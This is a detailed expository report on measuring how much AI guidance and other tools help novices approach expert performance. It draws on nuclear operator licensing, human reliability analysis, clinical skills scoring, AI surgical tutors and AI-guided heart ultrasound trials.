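During an NRC job performance measure, examiners don't check an applicant's work for them, and nobody else may read the procedure aloud. In the simulator, crew members can correct one another, but an applicant still loses points for an error that a crewmate caught. The deduction is based on what would have happened without the correction.

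This rule suits a test of individual competence, but researchers testing a tool also want to know whether the person and the tool succeed together. If a user reaches for the wrong valve and the tool's warning stops them, this is a failure under the NRC's rule, even though the final valve positions would be correct. Recording both the failure and the final positions would show that the tool prevented a bad outcome and that the user still needed it.

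To get a licence, an applicant must pass the written examination, the walkthrough as a whole, its administrative part and the simulator test, and must meet the medical requirements. A high score on one examination can't offset failure on another. An applicant who fails can reapply later and can ask the NRC to excuse them from retaking the parts they passed.

The licence certifies that a person met the standard under the conditions of the test, not how much a tool helped. For instance, the NRC licenses some operators on condition that they wear corrective lenses at work, but their test results don't show how much the lenses help. Researchers could use the NRC's scoring methods to find which steps a tool affects by comparing groups randomly assigned to work with or without the tool.

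### Predicting errors at each step

Engineers who assess the risk of nuclear accidents use human reliability analysis to estimate how often operators will make mistakes. An influential method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), comes from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (NUREG/CR-1278). An analyst using THERP divides a task into steps and finds a basic error probability for each in the handbook's tables. The analyst adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, then considers whether one error makes another more likely and whether someone will correct an error in time.

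Suppose each of the four critical steps in the pump task has an error probability of 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If instead all four errors have the same cause, such as misreading which pump to start, and always occur together, the chance is only 1%. Treating the steps as independent would then make the task look almost four times as risky as it is.

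When one action is a safeguard against an error in another, assuming the two are independent can instead understate the risk. Suppose an operator has a 1% chance of opening the wrong valve, and a colleague who checks the valve has a 1% chance of missing the mistake. Multiplying the two gives one undetected error in 10,000 attempts. If the colleague trusts the operator and barely looks, the true rate could be close to one in 100.

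THERP handles this with five levels of dependence. The formulas below give the probability that the second action fails given that the first has failed, where N is the second action's basic error probability.

| Dependence | Formula | Second action fails, if N = 0.01 | Both fail, if the first also has a 0.01 error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
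| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.51 | 0.0051 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the formulas, the first failure causes the second in 1 case out of 20 at low dependence, 1 in 7 at moderate dependence, and 1 in 2 at high dependence. In the remaining cases, the second action fails at its basic rate. The analyst chooses the level by asking, for example, whether the same people perform both actions and how close together the actions are.

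At high dependence, making the second person more careful achieves little. If the colleague's basic error probability fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the chance of missing the operator's mistake would only fall from 0.505 to 0.5005. Moving from high to low dependence would help much more, cutting the chance of a missed mistake from 0.505 to 0.06. Similarly, if someone asks a language model for an instruction and then asks the same model to check it, the check may add little protection if both answers contain the same misunderstanding, even if the model usually answers such questions correctly.

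The fractions in THERP's formulas are much less certain than they look, because its developers assigned them without a documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have continued to use them unchanged. Some guidance sets a minimum probability for a series of errors, because multiplying many small probabilities can produce an implausibly low estimate of risk.

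Herberger and Boring, at Idaho National Laboratory, point out that dependence can also be negative, meaning that an error makes a later success more likely. For example, an operator who has just caught a slip may read the next gauge more carefully. THERP's five levels, from zero to complete dependence, don't cover negative dependence.

A newer NRC model, published in 2021 as part of a method called IDHEAS-G, describes how failing one action changes the context of the next. In the pump task, opening the wrong valve might set off an alarm and leave less time for the remaining steps. Researchers testing a tool could study this directly by starting participants at the later step, some with the valve already in the wrong position and others with it in the right one.

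### Recovery from errors

Someone may correct an error before it does harm, so analysts multiply the probability of the error by the probability that nobody corrects it. If operators in the pump task set the wrong flow 5% of the time and then correct 80% of these errors, the probability of an uncorrected error is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%.

A tool that helped operators avoid half of their initial errors would reduce the rate of uncorrected errors to 0.5%. A tool that didn't change the initial errors but helped operators correct 90% of them instead of 80% would have the same effect.

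A tool can also help at one point and do harm at the other. Suppose it halves the initial error rate to 2.5% but makes operators less vigilant, so that they correct only 60% of the remaining errors. The probability of an uncorrected error is then 0.025 × 0.40, which is again 1%. A trial that recorded only the final flow would find no difference, even though the tool had halved the initial errors and doubled the chance that an error would go uncorrected.

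### How the methods treat training and experience

SPAR-H (NUREG/CR-6883), a simpler method that the NRC published in 2005, begins with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Analysts multiply these by factors for eight influences on performance, including stress, procedures and experience. Low experience or training, meaning less than six months, raises the probability of a diagnosis error tenfold and that of an action error threefold. High experience halves both. With everything else normal, the estimates are:

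| Training and experience | Diagnosis error | Action error |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Nominal | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| High | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

The low and high estimates differ by a factor of 20 for diagnosis and a factor of 6 for action. This suggests that a tool could help inexperienced operators more with deciding what is wrong than with taking the right action. This is only a hypothesis, because a particular tool may not be able to close a large gap between novices and experts.

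THERP's adjustments for experience depend on the kind of task and the workload. For routine step-by-step tasks under ordinary stress, THERP assigns novices and skilled operators the same error probability. For tasks that require more continuous monitoring and decisions, it doubles the probability for novices. Under a heavy workload, novices have twice the error probability of skilled operators on both kinds of task. If these adjustments are right, researchers who test a tool only on routine procedures under ordinary stress may find little difference between experience levels.

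THERP defines a novice as someone who has the required licence or certificate but less than six months' experience of the task. Such novices are closer to newly qualified staff than to partly trained users, so applying the multipliers to people without a licence would be guesswork.

Analysts can also lower an error probability to reflect better procedures or displays. This helps them estimate how an improvement would affect the safety of a whole plant, but it isn't evidence that the improvement works, because they assumed the benefit when they lowered the probability.

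### Testing students, operators and computerised procedures

Researchers have to watch people work to measure the benefit of AI assistance. Jooyoung Park, Ronald Boring, Thomas Ulrich and colleagues have compared students with licensed operators on the Rancor Microworld, a simplified simulator of a nuclear plant. The simulator is practical because students can learn it far more quickly than a full control room.

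Comparing students with operators can provide the unassisted and expert scores needed to calculate a gap share, but it doesn't measure uplift. Randomly giving half of each group a tool would let researchers estimate its effect on students and operators separately. A simplified simulator could also shrink the gap between the two groups. If part of an operator's skill is finding the right instrument among hundreds, that skill helps less on a simulator with a few dozen.

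Sharolyn Converse's 1995 evaluation of COPMA-II, a system that puts operating procedures on a computer, compared operators' performance with and without the system. Eight two-person teams of licensed operators learned to run a scaled-down reactor facility with paper procedures and with the computer. Each team then handled one simulated accident with paper and a different one with the computer.

During accidents, the teams made half as many errors with the computer as with paper, but they took longer to start the procedures. In normal operation, Converse found no difference in errors or time. Normal operation may have been too easy to show an improvement, or the computer may help only when operators have to keep track of a complicated procedure under pressure. With only eight teams, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

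The study concerned licensed operators, so it doesn't show how much computerised procedures would help partly trained users. Its total error count can't show whether the computer prevented missed steps, wrong settings or poor diagnoses. Scoring the accidents step by step, like job performance measures, would help separate these errors. It would also show whether the slower start mattered, because on a task with a strict time limit, an applicant who performs every step correctly but finishes late still fails.

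## How clinical procedures are scored and pass marks set

Medical examiners often score a performance in two ways, with a list of steps and with an overall judgement, because a student who carries out nearly every step of a procedure can still do it worse than an experienced doctor who leaves some out. The choice of scoring method affects any estimate of how close a tool has brought beginners to experts.

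### Checklists and global ratings

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), all students rotate through the same stations and perform a different short task at each, while examiners mark them on a form prepared in advance. Many stations use a standardized patient, an actor who presents the same symptoms to every student. Formats vary between exams. In *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, stations lasted ten minutes each and observers marked 40 items as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. In *An objective structured clinical exam to measure intrinsic CanMEDS roles*, examiners gave residents (doctors in specialist training) 0, 1 or 2 points for each item, plus a global rating, which is a single judgement of overall competence from 1 to 5.

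The objective structured assessment of technical skills (OSATS) applies the same idea to surgery. Trainees perform parts of operations, usually on models, and surgeons rate qualities such as respect for tissue and economy of movement. The method also includes step checklists, but many researchers use only the ratings.

Suppose a student and an experienced nurse each measure a patient's blood pressure. The student has an app that displays the next step. An examiner scores both with an eight-item checklist, made up for this example, and a five-point global rating.

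| Item | Student with the app | Experienced nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the patient's name | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about recent coffee or exercise | Yes | No |
| Supports the arm at heart level | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses the right size of cuff | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates the pressure by feeling the pulse | Yes | No |
| Lets the air out slowly | No | Yes |
| Records the reading to the nearest 2 units | Yes | Yes |
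| Explains the result | Yes | No |
| **Checklist score** | **7 of 8** | **5 of 8** |
| **Global rating** | **2 of 5** | **5 of 5** |

The student stops to read the screen before every step, leaves the cuff tight for too long, and then lets the air out so fast that the reading is unreliable. The nurse works quickly and gets an accurate reading. The student still scores two items higher than the nurse on the checklist, but three points lower on the global rating.

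### Do experts lose marks on checklists?

Hodges and colleagues reported a real case of this in 1999. They recruited 14 clinical clerks (medical students working on the wards), 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians. Each participant interviewed two standardized patients with psychiatric problems for 15 minutes each. An examiner scored every interview with a yes/no checklist and a global rating.

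The family physicians scored significantly higher than the clerks and residents on the global rating and significantly lower than both on the checklist. The proposed explanation is that experienced doctors recognise a likely pattern early and ask what they need to confirm it or rule it out, rather than working through a standard list of questions. They therefore lose marks on a checklist that rewards thoroughness.

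Participants also gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Diagnostic accuracy therefore doesn't explain the physicians' low checklist scores or their high global ratings. The examiners may have given them high global ratings for a confident manner.

Two psychiatry stations are a narrow basis for a general rule. In 2019, Wood and Pugh analysed 27 stations from three rounds of an examination for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, while only the global ratings rose at one. Wood and Pugh concluded that examiners should choose a scoring method to suit the examination's purpose, not because they believe one method detects expertise better.

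The two results may both be right. Wood and Pugh tested people still in training, whereas Hodges and colleagues found the drop among practising physicians. Checklist scores could rise throughout training and then fall once doctors start taking justified shortcuts.

A 2015 systematic review of 45 studies concluded that the evidence for checklists was not as weak as many educators had thought. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (2023), however, describes growing evidence that domain-based ratings, which judge areas such as communication separately, give more reproducible scores than checklists and distinguish levels of competence more accurately. It still supports a role for both methods.

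How closely checklist scores and global ratings agree seems to depend on the task. In OSCEs from two general practice courses, checklist scores accounted for up to 87% of the variation in global ratings at stations that tested procedures and management, but for as little as 35% at stations where students took a patient's history. *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, by Pell, Homer and Fuller, examines such disagreement as a sign of the assessment's quality. A large disparity at one station may mean that the checklist omits something examiners care about, or that examiners are judging something the station was not meant to test.

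The danger in a trial of an assistance tool is that the tool teaches beginners to complete the checklist. Suppose the student in the blood pressure example would have completed three items without the app and earned a global rating of 1. With the nurse as the expert benchmark, the gap share on the checklist is (7 − 3) / (5 − 3), or 200%, so the student appears to have outperformed the expert. On the global rating, it is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25%. If unassisted beginners already outscore the experts, as the clerks did in 1999, the gap share is meaningless.

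Scoring experts on the same form before the trial would show which items qualified people regularly skip. If skipping an item doesn't worsen the result, the researchers can remove it or stop treating it as evidence of expertise. They can also add a global rating by someone who doesn't know which participants had the tool, though a recording of a participant who keeps looking at a screen would reveal this.

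### Setting a pass mark

Someone has to decide how many checklist items a candidate must get right to pass. In the Angoff method, a panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone only just competent enough to pass, and estimates the probability that this candidate would get each item right. The pass mark is the sum of the items' average estimates.

For the blood pressure checklist, a panel might choose probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, in the order of the table. These add up to 5.6, so a candidate needs six items to pass. The student passes with seven and the nurse fails with five. The method sets a pass mark from the panel's expectations, but it can't correct a checklist that gives marks for the wrong things.

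The borderline-regression method uses the candidates' actual results. Examiners give each candidate both a checklist score and a global rating, and a statistician fits a straight line that predicts the first from the second. The pass mark is the predicted checklist score of a candidate whose global rating is "borderline". If the line is

checklist score = 40% + 10% × global rating

and a rating of 2 means borderline, the pass mark is 60%.

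This method works well for an ordinary examination with many candidates, but it can hide a tool's effect. Suppose everyone uses an app that adds 10 percentage points to their checklist score and leaves their global rating unchanged. The line moves up by 10 points, the pass mark rises to 70%, and the same people pass as before. Researchers who use the method should therefore calculate the pass mark from a separate group and fix it before the trial.

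Both methods let strength on some items make up for weakness on others. That is reasonable for items such as explaining the result, but the one item the student missed, releasing the air slowly, made their blood pressure reading unreliable. If that item were a critical step, the student would fail despite getting the other seven right. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* treats every item on its checklist for scrubbing, gowning and gloving before surgery as critical. It doesn't weight the items separately because missing any one of them should mean overall failure. On a longer checklist that mixes essential steps with courtesies, examiners need to identify the critical steps in advance and report failures on them separately from the total.

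### Mastery learning for central lines

Mastery learning requires every trainee to reach the same level and lets the training time vary, whereas most courses give everyone the same amount of training and accept that people will finish at different levels. Barsuk, McGaghie, Wayne and colleagues at Northwestern University in Chicago used mastery learning to teach residents to insert central lines, which are tubes that doctors place in a large vein in the neck or under the collarbone. A badly placed line can puncture an artery or a lung, and a contaminated one can cause a bloodstream infection.

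The residents first attempted the procedure on a simulator while an instructor scored them on a 27-item checklist. They then had teaching and supervised practice with feedback, and took the test again. An expert panel had set the pass mark at about 79%. Anyone who scored below it practised more and repeated the test until they passed.

In a 2009 study, the average score for lines in the neck rose from about 51% before training to 94% afterwards, and the average for lines under the collarbone rose from about 48% to 92%. The averages after training are close to the top of the scale, so the checklist might not distinguish a newly trained resident from a specialist with years of practice. The pass mark also needs a rule about critical steps, because a resident who completed 22 of the 27 items would score 81% and pass, even if one of the five missed items was essential for keeping the line sterile.

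In the intensive care unit, the trained residents reported fewer needle passes and fewer punctured arteries than residents who had learned in the traditional way. In a second study, the researchers counted bloodstream infections caused by central lines. The rate in the unit fell from 3.2 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day) to 0.5 after trained residents began working there. The rate in another intensive care unit at the same hospital was 5.0 over the study period.

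Neither study randomly assigned residents to the training, and in the first study the residents reported their own complications. Other changes in the unit may have contributed to the fall in infections, although the fall was large and the comparison with a second unit makes a hospital-wide improvement a less likely explanation. Few trials of training or assistance measure patient outcomes, and without those measurements it is unclear whether a higher checklist score benefits patients.

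Everyone who finishes a mastery learning course has passed, so comparing final pass rates between residents who practised with and without an AI tool would not show whether the tool helped. The useful measures are the first test score after a fixed amount of practice and the number of hours needed to reach the standard. The second resembles aviation researchers' count of the flight hours a simulator saves.

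### AI tutors in simulated brain surgery

A group at McGill University in Montreal has run several trials of AI tutors for surgery. Participants remove a simulated brain tumour on the NeuroVR, a virtual reality simulator whose handles reproduce the feel of tissue. They use an aspirator in the dominant hand to remove the tumour and forceps in the other to seal bleeding vessels.

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students to three groups. Each student performed five practice operations of five minutes each, then a more realistic one of up to 13 minutes. After each practice operation, the first group received feedback from an AI tutor called the Virtual Operative Assistant, which taught four measures: bleeding rate, maximum force with the forceps, acceleration of the forceps and distance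 between the instrument tips. The second group received feedback from a senior neurosurgery resident who watched remotely, and the third received none.

A different AI system, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), scored expertise from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). Experts who didn't know which group each participant was in also rated videos of the realistic operation on a seven-point OSATS scale.

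| Feedback | Students | Expertise score, first practice | Expertise score, last practice | OSATS, realistic operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 23 | −0.57 | 0.14 | 4.63 |
| Remote instructor | 24 | −0.60 | −0.62 | 4.40 |
| None | 23 | −0.53 | −0.56 | 3.86 |

The AI tutor produced a large gain on the expertise score, while the human instructor produced none. No two groups differed significantly on the OSATS ratings. The confidence interval for the AI tutor's effect ran from 0.59 points worse than the instructor to 1.06 points better, so the ratings don't establish that the two kinds of teaching were equally good.

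Each score favoured a different group. The AI tutor taught four of the 16 measures behind the expertise score, while the human instructors' learning objectives included all six OSATS categories. Fazlollahi and colleagues warn that using either score alone could therefore bias the comparison. They also suggest that the expertise score may miss things that instructors teach well, such as a systematic plan for removing the tumour.

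The students improved until their fourth operation, then levelled off below 0.33, the score that marks a senior expert on this scale. With 0.33 as the expert benchmark and the students without feedback as the unassisted group, the gap share is (0.14 + 0.56) / (0.33 + 0.56), or 79%. It would be lower if senior experts average more than 0.33. The plateau could be due to a tool ceiling or to students tiring at the end of a single session. Distinguishing between the two would require more sessions and a statistical model of the learning curve.

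### Skills that moved away from the expert level

*AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened to skills that the AI tutor did not teach. It reanalysed data from the tutored students and the control group, who received no feedback, and compared both with 14 neurosurgeons who had performed the same operation. Of 180 performance measures, 52 changed significantly in the tutored group but not in the control group, even though the tutor had given feedback on only four.

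The tutored students damaged less healthy tissue than the controls and reached the neurosurgeons' range, but they also moved more slowly. By the end, the average speed of their dominant hand was 6.5 millimetres per second below that of the controls, a gap nearly half the neurosurgeons' average speed of 13.5. The controls became faster at removing the tumour, while the tutored students did not improve significantly and finished further below the expert range. The final difference in removal rate between the groups was about a third of the neurosurgeons' average.

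The tutor may have taught caution at the expense of speed. That could be a good trade-off for a beginner in a real operation, and the experts who rated the videos gave the tutored students higher marks for economy of movement than the controls. But the trade-off was not visible in the total expertise score.

The count of 52 is less reliable than these individual results. The researchers did not adjust for the number of tests, and 180 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about nine significant results by chance if nothing had changed. Many of the measures also overlap. The differences in hand speed and tumour removal are much harder to dismiss, since each had a probability below 0.1% of arising by chance.

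### Real-time tutoring and human instructors

The remote instructors in the 2022 trial were at a disadvantage because they couldn't stand beside the student. In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 97 trainees to spoken AI feedback during the operation, in-person instruction or no real-time feedback. The AI group's composite score was 0.33 higher than that of the in-person group and 0.27 higher than that of the group without real-time feedback. The OSATS ratings were again similar, at 4.30 for AI feedback and 4.11 for in-person instruction. On the realistic operation, the AI-calculated score did not differ significantly between groups.

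In *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025) then tested whether instructors do better when they can see the AI system's data. ICEMS monitored 87 medical students and recorded an error when a measure stayed more than one standard deviation from the expert benchmark for over a second. In the first group, the system told the student what to correct. In the second, a neurosurgery resident read out the same words. In the third, a resident saw the same alert but explained the problem in their own way. All the students received feedback during practice operations two to five, but not during the first, the sixth or the realistic operation at the end.

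In the fifth practice operation, students given personal explanations scored 0.26 higher than those taught by the AI system alone. In the sixth, with the feedback off, the three groups' composite scores did not differ significantly. In the realistic operation, students given personal explanations averaged −0.14, significantly higher than both the −0.32 with the scripted resident and the −0.35 with the AI system alone.

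Giglio and colleagues suggest that fatigue might explain the result of the sixth operation, but the difference reappeared in the longer operation that followed. With only 28 to 30 students per group, chance may be as good an explanation. The trial also had no group without feedback, so it can't show how much any of the three methods helped. A single resident gave all the personal explanations, so the advantage could come from that resident's teaching rather than the method.

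Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance*, counted the corrections given to the same students. This works out at about 12 per student per practice operation with the AI system alone, 10 with the scripted resident and 6.5 with personal explanations. Only the last group needed significantly fewer as the session went on. The AI system kept repeating instructions, such as to use less force with the aspirator, apparently without giving students enough information to act on them. The counts leave out some errors because, when several occurred at once, the system flagged only the one highest on its list.

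The two papers differ on the realistic operation. Giglio and colleagues used risk scores calculated by ICEMS and found that students given personal explanations had significantly lower bleeding and injury risk than those taught by the AI system alone. Davidovic and colleagues used the simulator's recordings and found no significant difference in blood lost or healthy tissue removed. The only significant difference was that the students given personal explanations used less force with the aspirator. Blood loss varies a lot among beginners, so the study could have missed a real benefit. Still, the simulator measured the simulated harm directly, while the ICEMS scores are predictions of harm.

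Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, pooled four studies with 268 participants. AI tutoring raised OSATS ratings by 0.20 points compared with expert instruction (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39) but did not significantly change the AI-calculated expertise score. They rate the certainty of the OSATS result as low because it depends on one study with a high risk of bias, and they consider the gain too small to be clearly meaningful. The analysis also pools studies where the AI system replaced the instructor and studies where it supported one, although the Montreal results suggest that these are different treatments.

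In another trial in the Montreal series, listed in the clinical trials directory TrialX, the AI tutor pauses the operation after an error and plays a video of an expert. The main hypothesis concerns the composite score between the first and sixth operations. A pause might well raise that score, but the 2023 analysis is a reason to record hand speed and the rate of tumour removal as well.

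## What AI guidance does for beginners' ultrasound scans

The AI tutors in Montreal taught students on a simulator. Ultrasound guidance works during the scan, so researchers can test beginners on real patients. Most of the studies are about heart scans, and several report results for each view, which shows where guided beginners still fall short.

### How the guidance works

Caption Guidance, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2020, is software that guides users through heart scans. Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021) tested it with nurses in *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms*. The software uses only the live ultrasound image, with no sensors on the probe, to estimate image quality, how far the probe is from the best position and angle, and which movement would improve the view. It updates its directions ten times a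 second.

The developers trained the AI on scans by 15 sonographers, which provided more than five million data points linking a probe position to the image it produced. Sonographers and cardiologists added about 500,000 labels that graded images or suggested movements.

In the system Narang and colleagues describe, the screen shows the nurse roughly where to place the probe for each view and what the finished image should look like. As the nurse moves the probe, a bar called the quality meter rises or falls. Once the software recognises part of the heart, it can display a specific instruction, such as to rotate the probe slowly counterclockwise. If the nurse keeps the bar above a threshold for two seconds, the software saves a clip automatically. If that hasn't happened after two minutes, the nurse can save the best two seconds so far or keep trying.

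The developers set the threshold high so that the software would rarely save a poor clip automatically. As a result, it also fails to save some good ones, and many of the clips that nurses saved with the fallback option were usable.

### From finding a view to treating a patient

A heart scan can go wrong at several stages. The operator may fail to find the right view or to save a good clip of it. A cardiologist may misread a good clip, and a doctor may choose the wrong treatment after a correct reading. Caption Guidance helps the operator find the view and record it. In *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of AI for bedside ultrasound, Huh and Park (2026) argue that finding the view is often what limits beginners, and that neither experts nor software can later recover information the scan didn't capture.

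Automatic recording could help a beginner who passes through the right position without recognising it, but not one who never gets there. Researchers can't distinguish these two problems if a trial records only the final clips.

Schneider, Bartko and colleagues (2020) also tested part of the interpretation stage in *A machine learning algorithm supports ultrasound-naïve novices*. Nineteen first-year medical students used guidance to look for three views of the heart in three patients each. They recorded diagnostic-quality clips in 58%, 86% and 68% of attempts for the three views, compared with 86%, 100% and 100% for one expert. A second algorithm then estimated the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber, the left ventricle, pushes out with each beat. Using all of a patient's usable views, its estimates had an average bias of 3.0 percentage points with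 the students' clips and 2.3 with the expert's, which was not a significant difference.

Once a clip was good enough, it seems to have mattered little who recorded it. But the software measured only clips that passed its quality check, so the comparison leaves out the scans where the students failed. The quality grades also came from an algorithm rather than cardiologists.

### Eight nurses and 240 patients

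Narang and colleagues recruited eight nurses with no ultrasound experience and gave them a short course. Each nurse scanned 30 patients with Caption Guidance and tried to record ten views. A sonographer then scanned the same patients on the same type of machine without guidance. Five cardiologists judged whether each complete scan was good enough to answer particular questions.

The nurses' scans were adequate in 98.8% of patients (237 of 240) for judging the size of the left ventricle, for judging how well it pumps, and for detecting a significant amount of fluid around the heart. They were adequate for judging the size of the right ventricle in 92.5% of patients. The researchers had required the lower end of each confidence interval to be above 80%, and all four results met that standard.

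Results for single views varied much more. According to the FDA's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, the share of diagnostic clips ranged from 92.9% for the easiest view to 59.2% for the hardest. The hardest view shows the inferior vena cava, a large vein that carries blood to the heart.

A scan with several poor clips can still be adequate because a cardiologist can answer some questions from more than one view. The left ventricle appears in most of the ten views, so the cardiologist can often judge it from the best few. Similarly, the medical students got at least one of the three views in 91% of scans but all three in only 44%. Cardiologists judge the size of the inferior vena cava mainly from one view, and the nurses' scans were adequate for this in only 57.5% of patients, almost the same as the success rate for that view.

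The nurses also did less well with heavier patients. Their scans were adequate for judging the right ventricle in every patient with a body mass index below 25, but in only 84.8% of those with an index of 30 or more. For the tricuspid valve, the figures were 97.6% and 69.6%. A hospital whose patients are heavier than the study's should therefore expect lower averages than the published ones.

The nurses probably also differed in how often they succeeded. For the inferior vena cava view, the confidence interval ran from 43% to 75%. It would have been only about 53% to 65% if the 240 scans had been independent and every nurse had been equally likely to succeed. The extra width suggests that some nurses managed this view far more often than others. A typical nurse's success rate is hard to estimate from only eight nurses.

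Practice made no visible difference to the main results. Scans were adequate for judging the right ventricle in 95% of the nurses' first ten patients and 92.5% of their last ten. Left ventricle scores were so close to 100% from the start that they could hardly have improved.

The study also compared what the cardiologists concluded from the nurse scans and the sonographer scans. They reached the same conclusion about the size of the left ventricle for 95.7% of patients. However, most of the patients had a left ventricle of normal or borderline size, so calling every nurse scan normal would still have produced 88% agreement with the sonographer scans.

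The abnormal cases are more informative. The cardiologists saw an enlarged left ventricle in 27 patients on the sonographers' scans. On the nurses' scans of those patients, they saw it in 19 and judged the other eight normal or borderline. They did better with weak pumping, identifying it on the nurses' scans in 37 of 42 patients. Some of the eight missed cases may have been close calls that the cardiologists would also have read differently on a second sonographer's scan. Having two sonographers scan each patient would have shown how much disagreement to expect between qualified people.

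### How guided nurses compared with experts

Trost and colleagues used a very similar design to test HeartFocus, a rival system from the French company DESKi. Eight nurses in Bordeaux and New York had a half-day of training and practised on up to nine patients. They then scanned 240 patients with guidance, and seven experienced cardiologists and sonographers scanned the same patients without it. Five other cardiologists graded the scans without knowing who had made them.

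Every scan by a nurse or an expert was adequate for the same four questions, so this measure can't show a difference between the two groups, but their grades for single views differed. The table gives the percentage of patients for whom each group recorded a clip of diagnostic quality, alongside results for the nurses from the Caption Guidance study.

| View | Caption Guidance, nurses | HeartFocus, nurses | Unguided experts in the HeartFocus trial |
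|---|---|---|---|
| *Beside the breastbone* | | | |
| Long axis | 92.1 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Short axis, aortic valve | 66.3 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| Short axis, mitral valve | 75.8 | 90.8 | 99.6 |
| Short axis, papillary muscles | 92.9 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| *Near the tip of the heart* | | | |
| Four-chamber | 88.8 | 96.2 | 100 |
| Five-chamber | 78.8 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| Two-chamber | 71.3 | 82.5 | 98.3 |
| Three-chamber | 80.0 | 90.0 | 100 |
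| *Below the ribs* | | | |
| Four-chamber | 76.3 | 89.2 | 98.3 |
| Inferior vena cava | 59.2 | 77.5 | 98.3 |

The HeartFocus nurses came within four percentage points of the experts on three views but were about 21 points behind on the inferior vena cava. They scored higher than the Caption Guidance nurses on every view, but this doesn't prove that HeartFocus is the better software, because the patients, probes and graders were different. Both groups of nurses struggled with some of the same views, including the two-chamber view and the inferior vena cava, which suggests that these views are hard for beginners with either system.

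The way a nurse saved a clip was a strong clue to its quality:

| Recording mode | Share of saved clips | Diagnostic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 67.4% | 99.7% |
| Best-effort (the best clip so far, saved afterwards) | 21.3% | 93.9% |
| Manual | 11.3% | 40.5% |

Manual recordings made up about a ninth of the clips but about four-fifths of the inadequate ones (calculated from these figures). The software records automatically only when the image already looks good, so the difficult patients and views end up in the other two rows, and the table doesn't show that automatic recording makes clips better. A hospital could still use the pattern by asking a sonographer to check any scan where an important view was recorded manually.

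Caption Guidance was less often able to record automatically, doing so for 46.2% of the nurses' clips. The cardiologists judged 93.8% of these clips to be diagnostic. The results by view imply that roughly 65% of the remaining clips were diagnostic too.

Neither study had a group of nurses who scanned without guidance, so neither measures uplift. Trost and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that a later study have nurses scan both with and without guidance. DESKi paid for the HeartFocus trial, and several of the researchers work for it or own part of it. Blinded grading limits how much these ties could have affected the scores, but they could still have influenced the choice of endpoint and the decision not to include an unguided group.

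The FDA's summary also describes a small study in which sonographers scanned 50 patients with Caption Guidance and again without it. Image quality was comparable. Sonographers recorded diagnostic clips so often in both conditions that the guidance could have helped them only a little.

### Beginners with and without guidance

Chiu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment*, did include beginners who scanned without guidance. The full trauma scan is a quick search for internal bleeding in several parts of the body. This study covered only the space between the liver and the right kidney, where blood can collect after an injury.

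The researchers randomly assigned 30 nurses, nurse practitioners and emergency medical technicians, none of whom had used ultrasound, to scan with or without AI guidance. Each person scanned the same ten healthy volunteers and had three minutes per scan. Three experts graded the clips from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or above counted as acceptable for clinical use. Guided beginners recorded acceptable clips in 84% of scans (126 of 150), compared with 68% (102 of 150) for unguided beginners, an uplift of 16 percentage points.

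The median grade was 5 with guidance and 4 without. Since 5 is the top of the scale, at least half of the guided clips had the highest grade. The scale couldn't show quality differences among clips graded 5, so the one-point difference between the medians may understate the benefit. The share of acceptable clips is the more useful result because it had more room to rise.

The reported probability of seeing such a difference by chance, 0.2%, matches a test that treats all 300 scans as independent. But only 30 people made them, and each person's skill affected all ten of their scans, so the result is less certain than this figure suggests. After adjustment for other factors, guided scans also took about 14 seconds longer, with most of the extra time in the first few rounds. The trial shows that guidance helped people find the right place to look, but it could not test whether guidance helped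 them detect bleeding, because the volunteers were healthy.

In the randomized heart-scan trial by Kumar and colleagues, doctors who had practised with AI guidance for two weeks had faster times in the tests. All the doctors took the tests on another manufacturer's ultrasound system, because the researchers wanted to find out whether skills from the practice would transfer. The faster times therefore reflect what the doctors had learned from practising with guidance, rather than how fast they could scan while using it.

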